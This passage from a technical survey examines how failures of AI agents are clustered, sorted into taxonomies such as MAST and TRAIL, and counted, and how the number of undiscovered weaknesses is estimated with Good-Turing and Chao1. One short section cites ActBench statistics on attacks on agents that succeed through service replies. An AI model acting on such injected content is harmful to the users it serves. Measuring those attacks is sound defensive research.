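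Using a different model as judge is a cheaper precaution. In *Insights Generator*, Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes reports on recurring patterns in agent runs. They first used Claude Opus 4.6 both to write the reports and to judge them against reports from rival systems, then repeated the judging with GPT-5.4. The two judges' rankings had correlations of 0.99 and 0.95 on two benchmarks and 0.77 on a third. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on one company's model, although both judges could still accept the same plausible mistake.

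Manglik and colleagues also left one measure out of their main comparison because it scored each report against a list compiled from the systems' own findings. In a more independent test, human experts used the reports to improve an agent's harness. Performance rose by 30.4 percentage points with reports from Manglik and colleagues' system and by 16.2 points with reports from the best alternative. This shows that the reports helped people repair agents, but a report can be useful even if it lists the same weakness twice.

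### What a wrong explanation does to the groups

After the first stage, ProbeAgent doesn't go back to the logs. The pairwise judge compares explanations, triggers and corrections, and the model that checks the descriptions also relies on the explanations. An early mistake can therefore pass through every later check.

Suppose the model overlooks the sandbox's refusal in Run C and explains that the agent computed the result but never tried to save it:

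1. The new text is almost the same as the explanation for Run A, so their similarity is high and ProbeAgent links them.
2. If the pair does go to the judge, the triggers and corrections match, so it finds the same mechanism.
3. Runs A, B and C form a compact group that easily passes the group-level check.
4. The description "stops after the computation without trying to save the result" fits all three explanations, so ProbeAgent accepts it.

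The missing save now appears to have caused three failures instead of two. If Run C was the only example of an agent giving up after a refusal, that weakness disappears from the list. Adding an instruction to save the report won't fix Run C.

A wrong explanation can also make the list longer. If the model's explanation is that the agent in Run B mistakenly thought the user wanted only a number, Run B may get its own group, and the two missing saves then count as two weaknesses.

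Sibling tests might expose either mistake, but 404 of ProbeAgent's 565 groups have no linked sibling test. Replaying a few failures from each large group would help find failures that don't belong there, but not those that ProbeAgent wrongly put in other groups.

Research on robots gives an idea of how often explanations can be wrong. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) had a model explain videos of failed kitchen tasks, such as a robot dropping a pot. A second model compared these explanations with experts' explanations. They matched for 76% of the 100 simulated failures and 57% of the 30 real ones. These were 2025 models working from video, so the rates don't carry over directly to newer models reading agent logs.

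Even so, the groups Gupta and colleagues found covered all eight of the experts' categories. A category can appear on the list if the model explains a few of its failures correctly, so a list of causes can be more reliable than the failure counts for each cause. The list is less reliable for rare causes, since one wrong explanation may remove the only example.

### Other ways to group explanations

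Gupta and colleagues have a language model do the grouping itself. The model reads all the explanations and proposes a list of failure modes, repeating this with several wordings of the instructions. It then combines the lists and assigns each failure to one of the resulting modes. The model's assignments had an F1 score of 85.5%, compared with 32.4% for choosing the mode with the most similar embedding.

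The language model helped much more here than in ProbeAgent, where removing the pairwise judge made almost no difference. This may be because ProbeAgent compares explanations with other explanations in the same format, after centring their embeddings. A description of a robot failure and the short definition of a category are very different kinds of text, so their embeddings may not reliably show which category fits.

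Gupta and colleagues also tried BERTopic, a standard program that groups texts by their embeddings. It produced broad groups such as "robot planning failures", which mixed missing steps, wrong actions and actions in the wrong order. As with agent logs, the words in a text can show its subject without showing what went wrong.

Huang and colleagues' earlier system, ProbeLLM, searches for questions that language models answer wrongly, and it faces the same problem. A model compares each wrong answer with the right one and describes the error. ProbeLLM then embeds the question and this description together, so that groups reflect the error as well as the subject. The HDBSCAN algorithm finds dense clusters of embeddings and leaves isolated cases ungrouped.

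For each cluster, ProbeLLM gives a language model some typical failures from the centre and some from the edge. It pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The language model then describes the error and its limits. ProbeAgent compares each group with other failures, which helps to tell errors apart but doesn't show when the agent succeeds. For the group about missing JSON files, a comparison with runs that delivered JSON successfully might have shown whether the format mattered.

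Five annotators tested whether the failures in ProbeLLM's clusters belonged together. They saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test shows that the clusters look coherent to people, but it doesn't show that each has a single cause, because a failure can stand out for its subject. For example, one cluster of GPT-5.2's errors was about a specialised topic in spectroscopy.

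The clusters also depend on HDBSCAN's settings. Huang and colleagues took pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination of settings and measured how often each pair stayed together under the other combinations. The average ranged from 55% to 82%, depending on the tested model. At 55%, pairs were separated under almost half of the other combinations on average, though Huang and colleagues describe the clusters as stable.

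HDBSCAN left between 32% and 51% of ProbeLLM's cases ungrouped. ProbeAgent would keep each such case as a group of one. *AgentCompass* (2025), which also clusters agent errors with HDBSCAN, moves an ungrouped case into the nearest cluster if it fits well enough. The same failures can therefore produce considerably different numbers of groups, depending on how ungrouped cases are handled.

Other systems avoid embeddings. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), a model writes down the likely mechanism of each new failure and compares it with the descriptions of all existing groups. If none fits, it starts a new group. Comparing a failure with a description instead of its nearest neighbour should make chaining less likely. But the model can rewrite a group's name or description, and a series of small changes could broaden the group. The groups may also depend on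 the order in which the model processes the failures.

In *TraceSIR*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise clustering for often producing reports that are "overly coarse or weakly grounded". Their system gives each run one standard label that summarises its errors, then counts the labels. The totals are easy to read, but a run with two independent errors, such as Run F, can get only one label.

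The system from Manglik and colleagues proposes patterns after reading a sample of runs, then tests each one against the whole collection, which directly measures how common the pattern is. In one set of difficult academic questions, 94 of the 112 wrong answers that involved Python came from code that ran without errors but used the wrong mathematical model. Because a run can count towards more than one pattern, adding up the patterns doesn't give the number of weaknesses.

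*BankerToolBench* (2026), a set of investment banking tasks, involves people in grouping failures. A language model first describes the earliest step where the agent made a clear mistake. People then review clusters of these descriptions and settle on categories, with written rules for what each includes and excludes. A model uses those rules to classify every failure. The reviewers can merge groups that differ only in wording, but they still start from the model's account of what went wrong.

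## Failure taxonomies and what their categories measure

ProbeAgent's groups depend on which failures are in its collection. A taxonomy, by contrast, is a list of categories, like those in BankerToolBench, with written definitions that people can apply to any run, including runs by agents built later.

A taxonomy's fixed definitions let a developer compare this month's failures with last month's. But a category can be much broader than a single weakness. "Fails to deliver the result", for example, describes all four of Runs A to D. What a category's total means therefore depends on how broadly the category is defined.

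### Building the list

Several agent taxonomies come from grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published in 1967. Researchers who use it don't start with a theory of why agents fail. They read the records and derive the categories from what they find. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, describe three stages:

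1. In open coding, the analyst attaches short labels, called codes, to what happens in a record. Run A might get the codes "states the total in a message" and "stops without writing a file".
2. In axial coding, the analyst compares codes from different runs and combines related ones into categories. "Stops without writing a file" from Run A and "answers on screen only" from Run B could become "never saves the result".
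3. In theoretical coding, the analyst connects the categories in an explanation, for example that the agent treats the end of the computation as the end of the job.

The analyst keeps coding new runs and revising the categories until new runs stop adding any. Researchers call this point saturation.

Deciding which codes to merge takes the most judgement. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) merged codes that referred to the same mechanism. They separated failures that looked alike if they differed in cause, fix or the evidence needed to diagnose them. By these rules, Run C would need its own category because fixing it requires a change to the sandbox.

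Labels that are too narrow also cause problems. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Their first list of failure labels was very detailed, but some labels became catch-alls and others described the same repairable problem. They merged several, such as settling on an answer too early and failing to update it after finding better evidence, into "candidate mismanagement". They went back to the runs to assign the new labels because the old ones couldn't simply be converted.

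Saturation doesn't guarantee a complete list of failure categories. Suppose an analyst codes 20 runs at a time and stops after two rounds with no new category. A failure that occurs in one run per hundred has a 67% chance of not appearing in those 40 runs.

### MAST and TRAIL

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025, is the best-known example. It covers systems in which several agents work together. Six annotators used grounded theory on more than 150 records, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 failure modes in three categories: specification and system design, misalignment between agents, and verification and termination.

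Three annotators tested the definitions by independently labelling 15 records, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.88). But a rare failure mode may appear once or not at all in 15 records, so the figure mostly measures agreement on common modes.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labels individual errors and their locations. Its four annotators, who had experience in software engineering and debugging logs, found 841 errors in 148 records, an average of 5.68 per record. TRAIL has more than 20 categories under three headings: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. The last covers faults such as rejected logins and incorrect file permissions. Run C therefore clearly fits TRAIL's "environment setup error" category, but it has no obvious place in MAST, which concentrates on how agents reason and coordinate.

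### What the categories divide by

A taxonomy can sort failures by the stage of the work, the component at fault, the agent's visible behaviour or the mechanism behind that behaviour. Many taxonomies mix these criteria. In TRAIL, "environment setup error" identifies a component, "resource abuse" describes a behaviour (repeating tool calls), and "tool output misinterpretation" describes a mechanism. An agent that misreads a tool's output and therefore calls the tool 20 more times fits both "resource abuse" and "tool output misinterpretation".

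Li and colleagues avoid some of this overlap by giving each failure four separate labels. These record whether the agent or its surroundings were responsible, the type of failure, the stage of the work and the capability involved. For example, an agent may keep repeating a failing tool call. If the agent is ignoring a useful error message, they attribute the failure to its self-regulation, and a developer could add a limit on retries. If the request is valid but the outside service has changed, they attribute the failure to the external tool, and the developer needs to update the connection.

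Taxonomies disagree most clearly about stopping too early. "Premature termination" is one of MAST's 14 modes and one of the ten in *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which sorts its modes by where the failure appears in the run. In SearchAuditor, Liang and colleagues give each run one root cause, the earliest mechanism that put it on the path to failure, and treat premature stopping as a manifestation of that mechanism rather than a cause.

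Suppose two agents must identify a novelist from four clues, and both stop with a wrong name after checking two. The first agent never looked for evidence on the other clues. The second found a page showing that its candidate contradicted the third clue, but explained the contradiction away. SearchAuditor calls the first failure a "search coverage gap" and the second "constraint neglect". MAST could label both as premature termination, although an instruction to search more would probably help only the first agent.

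Liang and colleagues labelled 1,243 failed runs. In 25.0% of them, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved. The share was 35.6% among runs labelled as candidate mismanagement and 12.4% among those labelled as search coverage gaps.

Labelling failures by mechanism has drawbacks too. An annotator can see that an agent stopped but has to infer why. SearchAuditor's six categories are specific to searching, and none covers an agent that computes a total but doesn't save it.

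### One wrong answer in three taxonomies

In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find the smallest cube that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two ways. No such cube exists, because no cube is the sum of two positive cubes (Fermat's Last Theorem). The agent answered 1729, which equals 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³ but isn't a cube. It had noted this near the start of the run and concluded that 1729 was not the answer.

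| Taxonomy | Label that fits | Heading | Labels allowed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchAuditor | Constraint neglect | None | One |
| MAST | Reasoning-action mismatch | Misalignment between agents | Several |
| TRAIL | Instruction non-compliance | Reasoning | One for each error |

SearchAuditor's annotators assigned its label. The other two labels are the closest matches to the published definitions, but another reader might choose differently. For example, "Disobey task specification", from a different MAST category, would also fit. MAST's heading is particularly misleading here because the run involved only one agent.

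If 100 runs failed in this way, one report could attribute the failures to neglected constraints, another to poor coordination and a third to faulty reasoning. Nobody could convert one report's totals into another's without going back to the runs. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) had a smaller version of this problem and used a language model to translate its system's findings into TRAIL's categories before it could compare them with the human labels.

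Papers that use the same taxonomy can still report percentages that aren't comparable. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports 32.3% for misalignment between agents. The shares of the six modes in that category add up to 32.3%, which suggests that the figure is a share of all labels. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports 67.8% for the same category, but as a share of conversations. A conversation can count in several categories, so the three category figures add up to 214.8%. The gap between 32.3% and 67.8% therefore doesn't show that the second set of agents coordinated worse.

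### How consistently people and models apply the labels

People can apply the same written definitions differently. In a pilot by Li and colleagues, agreement (kappa) was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between categories were unclear. In their final check on 150 failures from GitHub, two people reached 0.71 on who or what was responsible and 0.65 on the type of failure. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached a kappa of 0.398 on "grounding", which covers errors such as stating a count without confirming it.

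Agreement also tends to fall as categories become narrower. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several models discuss a question before answering. Three annotators labelled each of 200 failed debates and could choose several labels. The paper measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of labels two annotators both chose divided by the number that either chose. Agreement was 0.82 for six broad categories and 0.73 for the detailed labels beneath them.

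Pitre and colleagues' automatic labels scored 0.91 and 0.84 against the final human labels, but these are F1 scores and can't be compared directly with Jaccard similarities. For two sets of labels with a Jaccard similarity of *J*,

F1 = 2*J* / (1 + *J*)

On this scale, agreement among the human annotators would be about 0.90 and 0.84. The conversion is only approximate for averages, but it suggests that the program matched the final labels about as well as the annotators matched one another.

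Models do much worse when they have to choose a single root cause. The best system in Liang and colleagues' tests chose the correct category out of six in 54.8% of runs. GPT-5.5 was correct in 52.0% when it read the whole record once.

Differences between the two tasks probably explain much of the gap. Pitre and colleagues' program first condenses each debate into a card of errors and supporting evidence. It can then assign every label that applies, without having to identify which error mattered most. Liang and colleagues' reference labels also came from one annotator per run, so a second annotator might have accepted some of the models' "wrong" answers.

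### Taxonomies written by models

Several systems now have language models write the taxonomy. AutoTraceGT, by Lu and colleagues, automates grounded theory. One model codes each run and attaches a quotation as evidence, another forms categories from a batch of runs, and a third compares these with the existing list. The process stops when the number of new categories stays below a set limit for two rounds in a row. The third model is instructed to merge new categories into existing ones whenever they are compatible, which may be part of the reason the list stops growing.

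Lu and colleagues compared the results with failure modes that experts had identified on three sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Human modes recovered | AutoTraceGT categories with a human match | Individual explanations matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA, research questions | 73.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% |

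The last column is the share of runs for which AutoTraceGT's list covered the expert's explanation of the failure. On GAIA, the list recovered almost three quarters of the experts' failure modes but covered the explanations for only 58.0% of the runs. A list can therefore include most of the experts' modes and still have no suitable label for many failures.

Categories without a human match may still be valid. One describes an agent that announces a change of plan but never carries it out. The experts had sorted errors by module, such as planning or action, and this error falls between two modules. All these comparisons used GPT-5 to identify matches, so the percentages depend on what it counted as a match.

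*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaMAST, which generates a separate taxonomy for each system. AdaMAST groups failures by whether fixing them requires a change to the harness or how it coordinates agents, a change to one agent's role, or more knowledge of the subject.

Before accepting a taxonomy, AdaMAST tests whether four language models apply it consistently:

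1. Each model looks for errors in the same five runs, which AdaMAST set aside for this test.
2. The models reconcile their findings and keep errors that at least two of them support.
3. They assign each error to a broad area and then to a specific code, and discuss disagreements.
4. AdaMAST accepts the taxonomy if the average kappa between pairs of models is at least 0.75 for the broad areas and coverage is at least 70%. Otherwise, it merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again on five more runs, for up to five rounds.

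Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that this test doesn't show that the codes are correct, since the models can agree on a wrong label. The threshold also applies only to the broad areas, so a taxonomy could pass even if the models often disagree about specific codes.

A panel of models labelled TRAIL's runs using both AdaMAST's induced codes and TRAIL's own categories. At the level of broad areas, the panel's agreement with human experts (kappa) was 0.682 with AdaMAST's codes and 0.516 with TRAIL's categories. This is good evidence that people can recognise the induced codes, although it doesn't test the specific codes.

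Cemri and colleagues argue that each system needs its own taxonomy. AdaMAST's lists for six subject areas had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.14, the same as two lists of 20 codes that share five. The similarity rose to 0.50 after the team translated the codes into more general failure families. Some of the difference could come from variation in how the model names and divides failures, and comparing two lists for the same area would help show how much. Lu and colleagues made that kind of comparison for AutoTraceGT and found that lists from repeated runs on the same tasks were significantly more alike than lists from different tasks or models.

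A general list of failures may still be enough in practice. Cemri and colleagues had a coding agent check its own work against a list before submitting it. The agent solved 34 of 50 tasks with MAST's general list and 35 with AdaMAST's, compared with 30 when it checked its work without a list and 25 when it didn't check at all.

### Why a large share can mislead

A label's share of failures doesn't show what to fix first, because the label may be just as common in the tests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found with ActBench that service replies carried 84.9% of the successful attacks but also made up 84.6% of the labelled tasks.

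The adjusted comparison of service replies with local files gave an odds ratio of 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so either route could be more dangerous.

Dividing the successful attacks of each kind by the number of times the agent encountered that kind is the obvious remedy, but it was unreliable here. This is because Pakhomov and Nijkamp could identify the first encounter in 96.7% of cases for service replies but only 69.3% for the rest.

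Researchers' other choices also affect each category's share of failures. Deshpande and colleagues gave TRAIL's programming agent extra constraints, such as a limit on output length, to provoke errors. TRAIL's proportion of instruction errors is therefore weak evidence of how common they are in ordinary use.

In SearchAuditor, search coverage gaps account for 22.8% of failures overall. The share was 29% to 33% for the agents that searched least and 16% to 19% for those that searched most, so the overall share depends on which agents were tested. Liang and colleagues also discarded about a quarter of the 1,674 failures they started with, including runs with several equally important errors, so failures like Run F don't appear in any of the shares.

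The mix of failures also varies with the source of the reports. Li and colleagues found that their 397 failures from research papers more often involved planning and reasoning, while their 1,196 from GitHub more often involved tools and infrastructure. They note that this difference may reflect what researchers and GitHub users notice and report.

Shares among failures also leave out how often the same errors occur in successful runs. Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful debates without telling the labelling model how they had ended, and 91.2% contained at least one error. Some categories were far more common in failed debates, but others made no difference:

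| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors occurred in a third of the failures but were just as common among successes. Persistent wrong framing appears much more important, but the label may partly restate the outcome, since a debate in which agents keep a wrong framing until the end is likely to produce a wrong answer almost by definition. Researchers would have to change the framing and replay the debate to find out whether the label identifies a cause.

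### Checking coverage, routing repairs and tracking change

A taxonomy works well as a checklist of failures to look for, and comparing two taxonomies can show what one leaves out. Li and colleagues found that 63% of the GitHub failures they studied belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. They included failures involving single agents, tools and infrastructure, which MAST wasn't designed to cover, but MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

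Teams can also use categories to direct failures to the people who can repair them, especially if the categories identify a component or a type of fix. An engineer responsible for the sandbox can take all the environment setup errors without reading the rest. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), from the MAST team, worked with IBM Research to apply MAST to agents that handle IT incidents, so developers could see how the agents failed as well as how often.

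Some of the problems with shares matter less for tracking change, provided the tasks, the judge and the definitions stay the same. The study of training for collaboration used the official MAST instructions to label conversations from before and after training. The share with coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, and the share with verification or termination failures fell from 58.8% to 53.5%. The share with specification and system design failures barely changed, from 88.2% to 88.3%. A judge that labels too many conversations as failures in both sets can still detect a fall, unless training changes the agents' writing in a way that affects the judge's labels.

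A reliable fall of 5.8 percentage points could mean that the training removed one common coordination error or that it made a dozen slightly rarer. To tell which happened, an analyst has to look for groups of failures within the category.

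## How many distinct weaknesses a failure count represents

Sorting the same failures both into fixed categories and by cause can show how many different causes a category contains. Huang and colleagues did this with 961 ProbeAgent failures. A taxonomy of eight categories covered 956 of them, while ProbeAgent's own method sorted the failures by cause into 505 groups. The largest category, "incomplete", had 264 failures from 163 different groups. The largest group had only 11 failures.

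The instruction violation and verification failure categories were similarly mixed, with failures from 107 and 102 groups respectively. These numbers can't be added because a group can have failures in several categories.

The 961 failures could therefore represent eight weaknesses or 505. Eight is too few to guide repairs. The "Incomplete" category, for example, covers agents that plan a tool call without making it and agents that finish a computation without saving the result, and a reminder to save would help only the second kind. But 505 is hard to defend, because 381 of those groups contain a single failure, which can't show a tendency to repeat an error.

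### How one setting changes the total

ProbeAgent splits more groups when its similarity margin, the required gap between a group and its closest outsider, is larger. Huang and colleagues report totals for two collections, which need to be kept apart:

| Failures in the collection | Margin | Groups | Groups with a single failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 961 | 0.05 | 505 | 381 (75%) |
| 961 | 0.20 | 665 | 627 (94%) |
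| 1,244 | 0.02 | 565 | 361 (64%) |
| 1,244 | 0.05 | 659 | About 494 (75%) |

With no margin, chains of similar failures reduced the 961 failures to 23 groups. The same failures can therefore give totals of 23, 505 or 665 without any change to the explanations or the model that judges them. The smaller collection has more groups at its strictest setting than the larger one has at its loosest.

In the full collection of 1,244 failures, only 204 of the 565 groups have more than one failure, so at least 332 of the 536 accepted descriptions must each describe just one failure. These descriptions may be accurate, but they don't yet describe a pattern that several failures share.

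Huang and colleagues chose the margin of 0.02 because it produced more groups shared by different agents (27 instead of 13), while agreement on held-out failures hardly changed (88.5% instead of 89.3%). That choice is sensible for finding common problems, but it isn't evidence that the true number of weaknesses is closer to 565 than to 659, especially since the agreement score barely detects over-splitting.

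Huang and colleagues found that pairs of agents differing only in model version or harness shared more groups of failures than other pairs did, at margins of both 0.02 and 0.05. At 0.02, the nine related pairs shared 0.67 groups on average, and the 181 other pairs shared 0.19. At 0.05, the averages fell to 0.44 and 0.07.

New failures also kept producing new groups at 0.05. Both collections had about 53 groups per 100 failures, even though one was almost a third larger. If the search were running out of new weaknesses, the larger collection should have had fewer groups per failure. Either many weaknesses remain undiscovered or the method keeps putting old weaknesses into new groups.

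### Estimating what a search has missed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they haven't caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' methods to software testing. It treats each test input as a caught insect and some property of the run, such as the path it took through the program, as the insect's species. Applied to agents, each failure would be an insect and each group of failures a species.

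The methods use rare species to infer how many remain unseen. A species found hundreds of times provides almost no evidence about unseen ones, while many species with a single specimen suggest that there are more to find. Treating failures as specimens and groups as species, let *n* be the number of failures, *S* the number of groups, *f*₁ the number of groups with one failure and *f*₂ the number with two.

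The Good-Turing estimator gives the chance that the next failure will belong to a new group:

*U* = *f*₁ / *n*

If we remove one failure at random, its group disappears only if it had no other members, which happens with probability *f*₁/*n*. The removed failure stands in for the next one we would find, so *f*₁/*n* is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the next failure belongs to a new group. Alan Turing developed this estimator during the Second World War while working on the Enigma codes.

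The Chao1 estimator gives the total number of groups, including those the search hasn't found:

*T* = *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

If rare groups mostly have one failure and seldom two, the search has barely reached them, and it has probably missed others. (Böhme's version multiplies the added term by (*n* − 1)/*n*, which makes little difference here.)

Suppose a search on the report-writing agent finds 100 failures, and an analyst sorts them into 20 groups. Eight groups have one failure and four have two. A second analyst uses a stricter method that treats a missing CSV file and a missing JSON file as different problems, and separates explanations that differ only in wording. The second analyst gets 60 groups. Forty-five have one failure and eight have two.

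| | 20 groups | 60 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with one failure | 8 | 45 |
| Groups with two failures | 4 | 8 |
| Chance that the next failure is new | 8/100 = 8% | 45/100 = 45% |
| Estimated total | 20 + 64/8 = 28 | 60 + 2,025/16 ≈ 187 |

The first analyst would conclude that about eight weaknesses remain undiscovered and might stop searching, while the second, using the same 100 failures from the same agent, would conclude that about 127 remain and ask for a much larger budget. Over-splitting tripled the number of groups but multiplied the estimated number of undiscovered ones by about 16, because Chao1 squares the number of single-failure groups.

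ProbeAgent's published totals show the same effect. For the 1,244 failures, the Good-Turing estimate is 361/1,244, or 29%, at a margin of 0.02 and about 40% at 0.05. For the 961 failures, it is 40% at 0.05 and 65% at 0.20. These percentages assume that the groups cover the whole collection. If any of the totals came from a run that held out a quarter of the failures, its percentage would be higher. Either way, raising the margin makes the search look less complete even though no new tests were run.

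### Checking the small groups by hand

The most direct way to tell over-splitting from real variety is to compare each small group with its closest neighbours and merge those with the same cause. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, did this for ordinary programs. Ten fuzzers running on 24 programs produced 341,595 bug reports. An automatic rule based on the type of crash and the top three function names reduced these to 409 groups. Two professional software engineers then checked the groups for duplicates and arrived at 235 bugs.

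The automatic rule did nearly all the grouping, but its total was still 74% too high. There is no reason to expect the same percentage for agent failures, so an analyst can't correct ProbeAgent's count by dividing its 565 groups by 1.74. But the example shows that people can check a few hundred groups after a program has grouped hundreds of thousands of reports.

If there are too many groups to check, the analyst can take a random sample of the single-failure groups and count how many belong in other groups. Suppose 30 of the second analyst's 45 single failures belong in larger groups. Merging them would leave 15 single failures and lower the Good-Turing estimate from 45% to 15%. Chao1 would also fall, but its exact value would depend on whether the merges changed the number of two-failure groups.

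The estimate is also less certain for small collections. Böhme cites a proof that the Good-Turing estimator's mean squared error is less than 1/*n*. For 100 failures, this guarantees only that the typical error is below ten percentage points, so when the estimate is 8%, the true value could easily be 2% or 15%. For 1,244 failures, the limit is just under three points. Both limits apply only if the estimator's assumptions hold.

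### Why an adaptive search breaks the assumptions

Both estimators treat failures as independent draws from a fixed distribution. If the missing save causes 20% of failures at the start, it must also have a 20% chance of causing each later failure, whatever has already turned up. A random sample of tasks comes close to meeting this assumption, but an automated search departs from it by design because it uses earlier failures to choose the next tests.

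The first analyst's 100 failures included eight groups with one failure each. If the search then tests only variations of the missing save and finds 300 more failures of that kind, the Good-Turing estimate falls from 8% (8/100) to 2% (8/400). This makes the search seem almost complete, even though the additional tests covered no new areas.

Sibling tasks can distort the result even more. Suppose the search instead builds a sibling for each of the eight failures that are alone in their groups, and each error recurs once. There are now 108 failures, with no groups of one and 12 groups of two. The Good-Turing estimate is zero and Chao1 gives a total of 20. No weaknesses seem to be missing, even though the search has found none of the eight that Chao1 had estimated were undiscovered.

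ProbeAgent does much the same thing. Each new failure label adds three sibling tasks to the queue. After three consecutive attempts to build siblings, ProbeAgent must explore again, in the task category with the fewest accepted tests. The siblings make known errors more common, while the exploration rule samples neglected categories more often than a fixed distribution would. Huang and colleagues left siblings out of their matched comparison of agents because they build them specifically to reproduce a failure, and estimates of undiscovered weaknesses should exclude them too.

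Böhme calls this problem adaptive bias. Many fuzzers have it because they keep inputs that reach new code and alter them to find more. He argues that the bias shrinks during a long run, as new discoveries become rarer and the search changes less. In experiments that ran AFL, an adaptive fuzzer, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, the estimators were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs.

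One of Böhme's examples shows how the estimates behaved over time. AFL tested a library that reads image files, and the species were paths through the program:

| Time | Paths found | Paths seen once | Paths seen twice | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | About 6,370 |
| 24 hours | About 5,090 | 95 | 42 | About 5,200 |
| 7 days | 5,392 | Not given | Not given | 5,408 |

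After a day, the fuzzer AFL seemed to have found 98% of the paths, but by the end of the week it had found more paths than the one-day estimate of the total. That estimate was only about 4% below the final one, but it drew on 125 million inputs. Agent searches have hundreds or thousands of runs, which may never be enough for the estimator's bias to become small.

Early forecasts can be much worse. After ten minutes, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the library's statements, and Böhme's method predicted that it would reach 71.7% by 15 minutes. It reached 83.3%. He attributes the jump to adaptive sampling. The fuzzer had presumably found an input that let it reach a new part of the program. A search for agent failures could make a similar jump when it first tries, say, a task with two databases.

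A more serious problem is adaptive bias, in which the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search learns. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that this bias makes the standard estimators underestimate the remaining risk, and introduced two new classes of estimators to correct for it. These corrections were designed for fuzzers and would need testing on agent searches before anyone relied on them there.

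A simpler remedy is to make the estimate from a separate random sample. The developer still runs the adaptive search to find failures, but also runs the agent on tasks chosen at random from a fixed set and applies the estimators only to failures from those tasks. This takes more runs and finds fewer failures per run, but the 8% would then be the chance that the next failure on a task drawn from that set belongs to a group not yet seen in the random sample.

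The choice of tasks still limits what the estimate covers. Huang and colleagues counted groups separately for each starting task. In ProbeAgent's searches with 16 of its agents, tests built from five starting tasks produced about 94% of the groups. One customer-service task for a bank led to 162 groups. Even a perfect estimate of what remains to be found around those tasks would be little help in judging an agent that writes legal summaries.

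Both estimators also assume that new items don't change how earlier ones are classified. Catching more beetles doesn't change the species of those already caught, but new failures can change how ProbeAgent groups old ones, because its similarity scores and thresholds depend on the whole collection. An analyst should therefore fix the group definitions before using either estimator and apply them unchanged to new failures.

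### When one run contains several new errors

Good-Turing has another problem when a single run can belong to several groups, as it can in ProbeAgent, where each diagnosed error counts as a failure. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an invented program that has one very long, rarely used branch. The hundredth test is the first to enter this branch, and it executes about a thousand new blocks of code. The number of blocks seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 tests gives 10.21. This can be read as the expected number of new blocks per test, but it can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

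The solution is to count the runs that contain at least one such block. Here, 3 of the 100 runs do, so the estimated chance that the next run will reveal something new is 3%. On eight real programs, this estimator's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester who used Good-Turing to decide when to stop would waste seven times as much testing time as one who used this estimator.

Suppose 40 failed agent runs contain 100 diagnosed errors, and eight of the errors are the only members of their groups. Five of the eight come from one run, and the other three from separate runs. The Good-Turing estimate of the expected number of new groups in the next failed run is 8/40, or 0.2. Only four runs contain any of these eight errors, so the estimated chance that the next failed run will reveal any new group is 4/40, or 10%. A developer deciding whether another run is worthwhile needs the second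 figure.

### Counting large groups more than small ones

A total also hides how unevenly the failures are distributed. If 100 failures fall into four groups of 70, 10, 10 and 10, most of the trouble comes from one weakness. The effective number of groups takes this into account:

*E* = 1 / Σ *p*ᵢ²

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of failures in group *i*. In this example, the sum is 0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.52, so the effective number is 1/0.52, or about 1.9. The 0.52 is the chance that two failures, each picked at random from the whole collection, belong to the same group. Four equal groups of 25 would have an effective number of exactly 4.

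In the cxxfilt experiment by Klees and colleagues, three of the nine bugs produced 98% of the crashes, and the effective number of bugs was between two and three. That number describes the crashes well, but a developer who fixed only three bugs would leave six in the program.

The effective number is less sensitive than Chao1 to a handful of stray single failures, since each adds very little to the sum. It still rises when a method breaks up the large groups. Suppose the remaining groups in the earlier example have these sizes:

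| | 20 groups | 60 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of groups with three or more failures | 30, 18, 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 3 | 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3 |
| Effective number | 6.6 | 29.8 |

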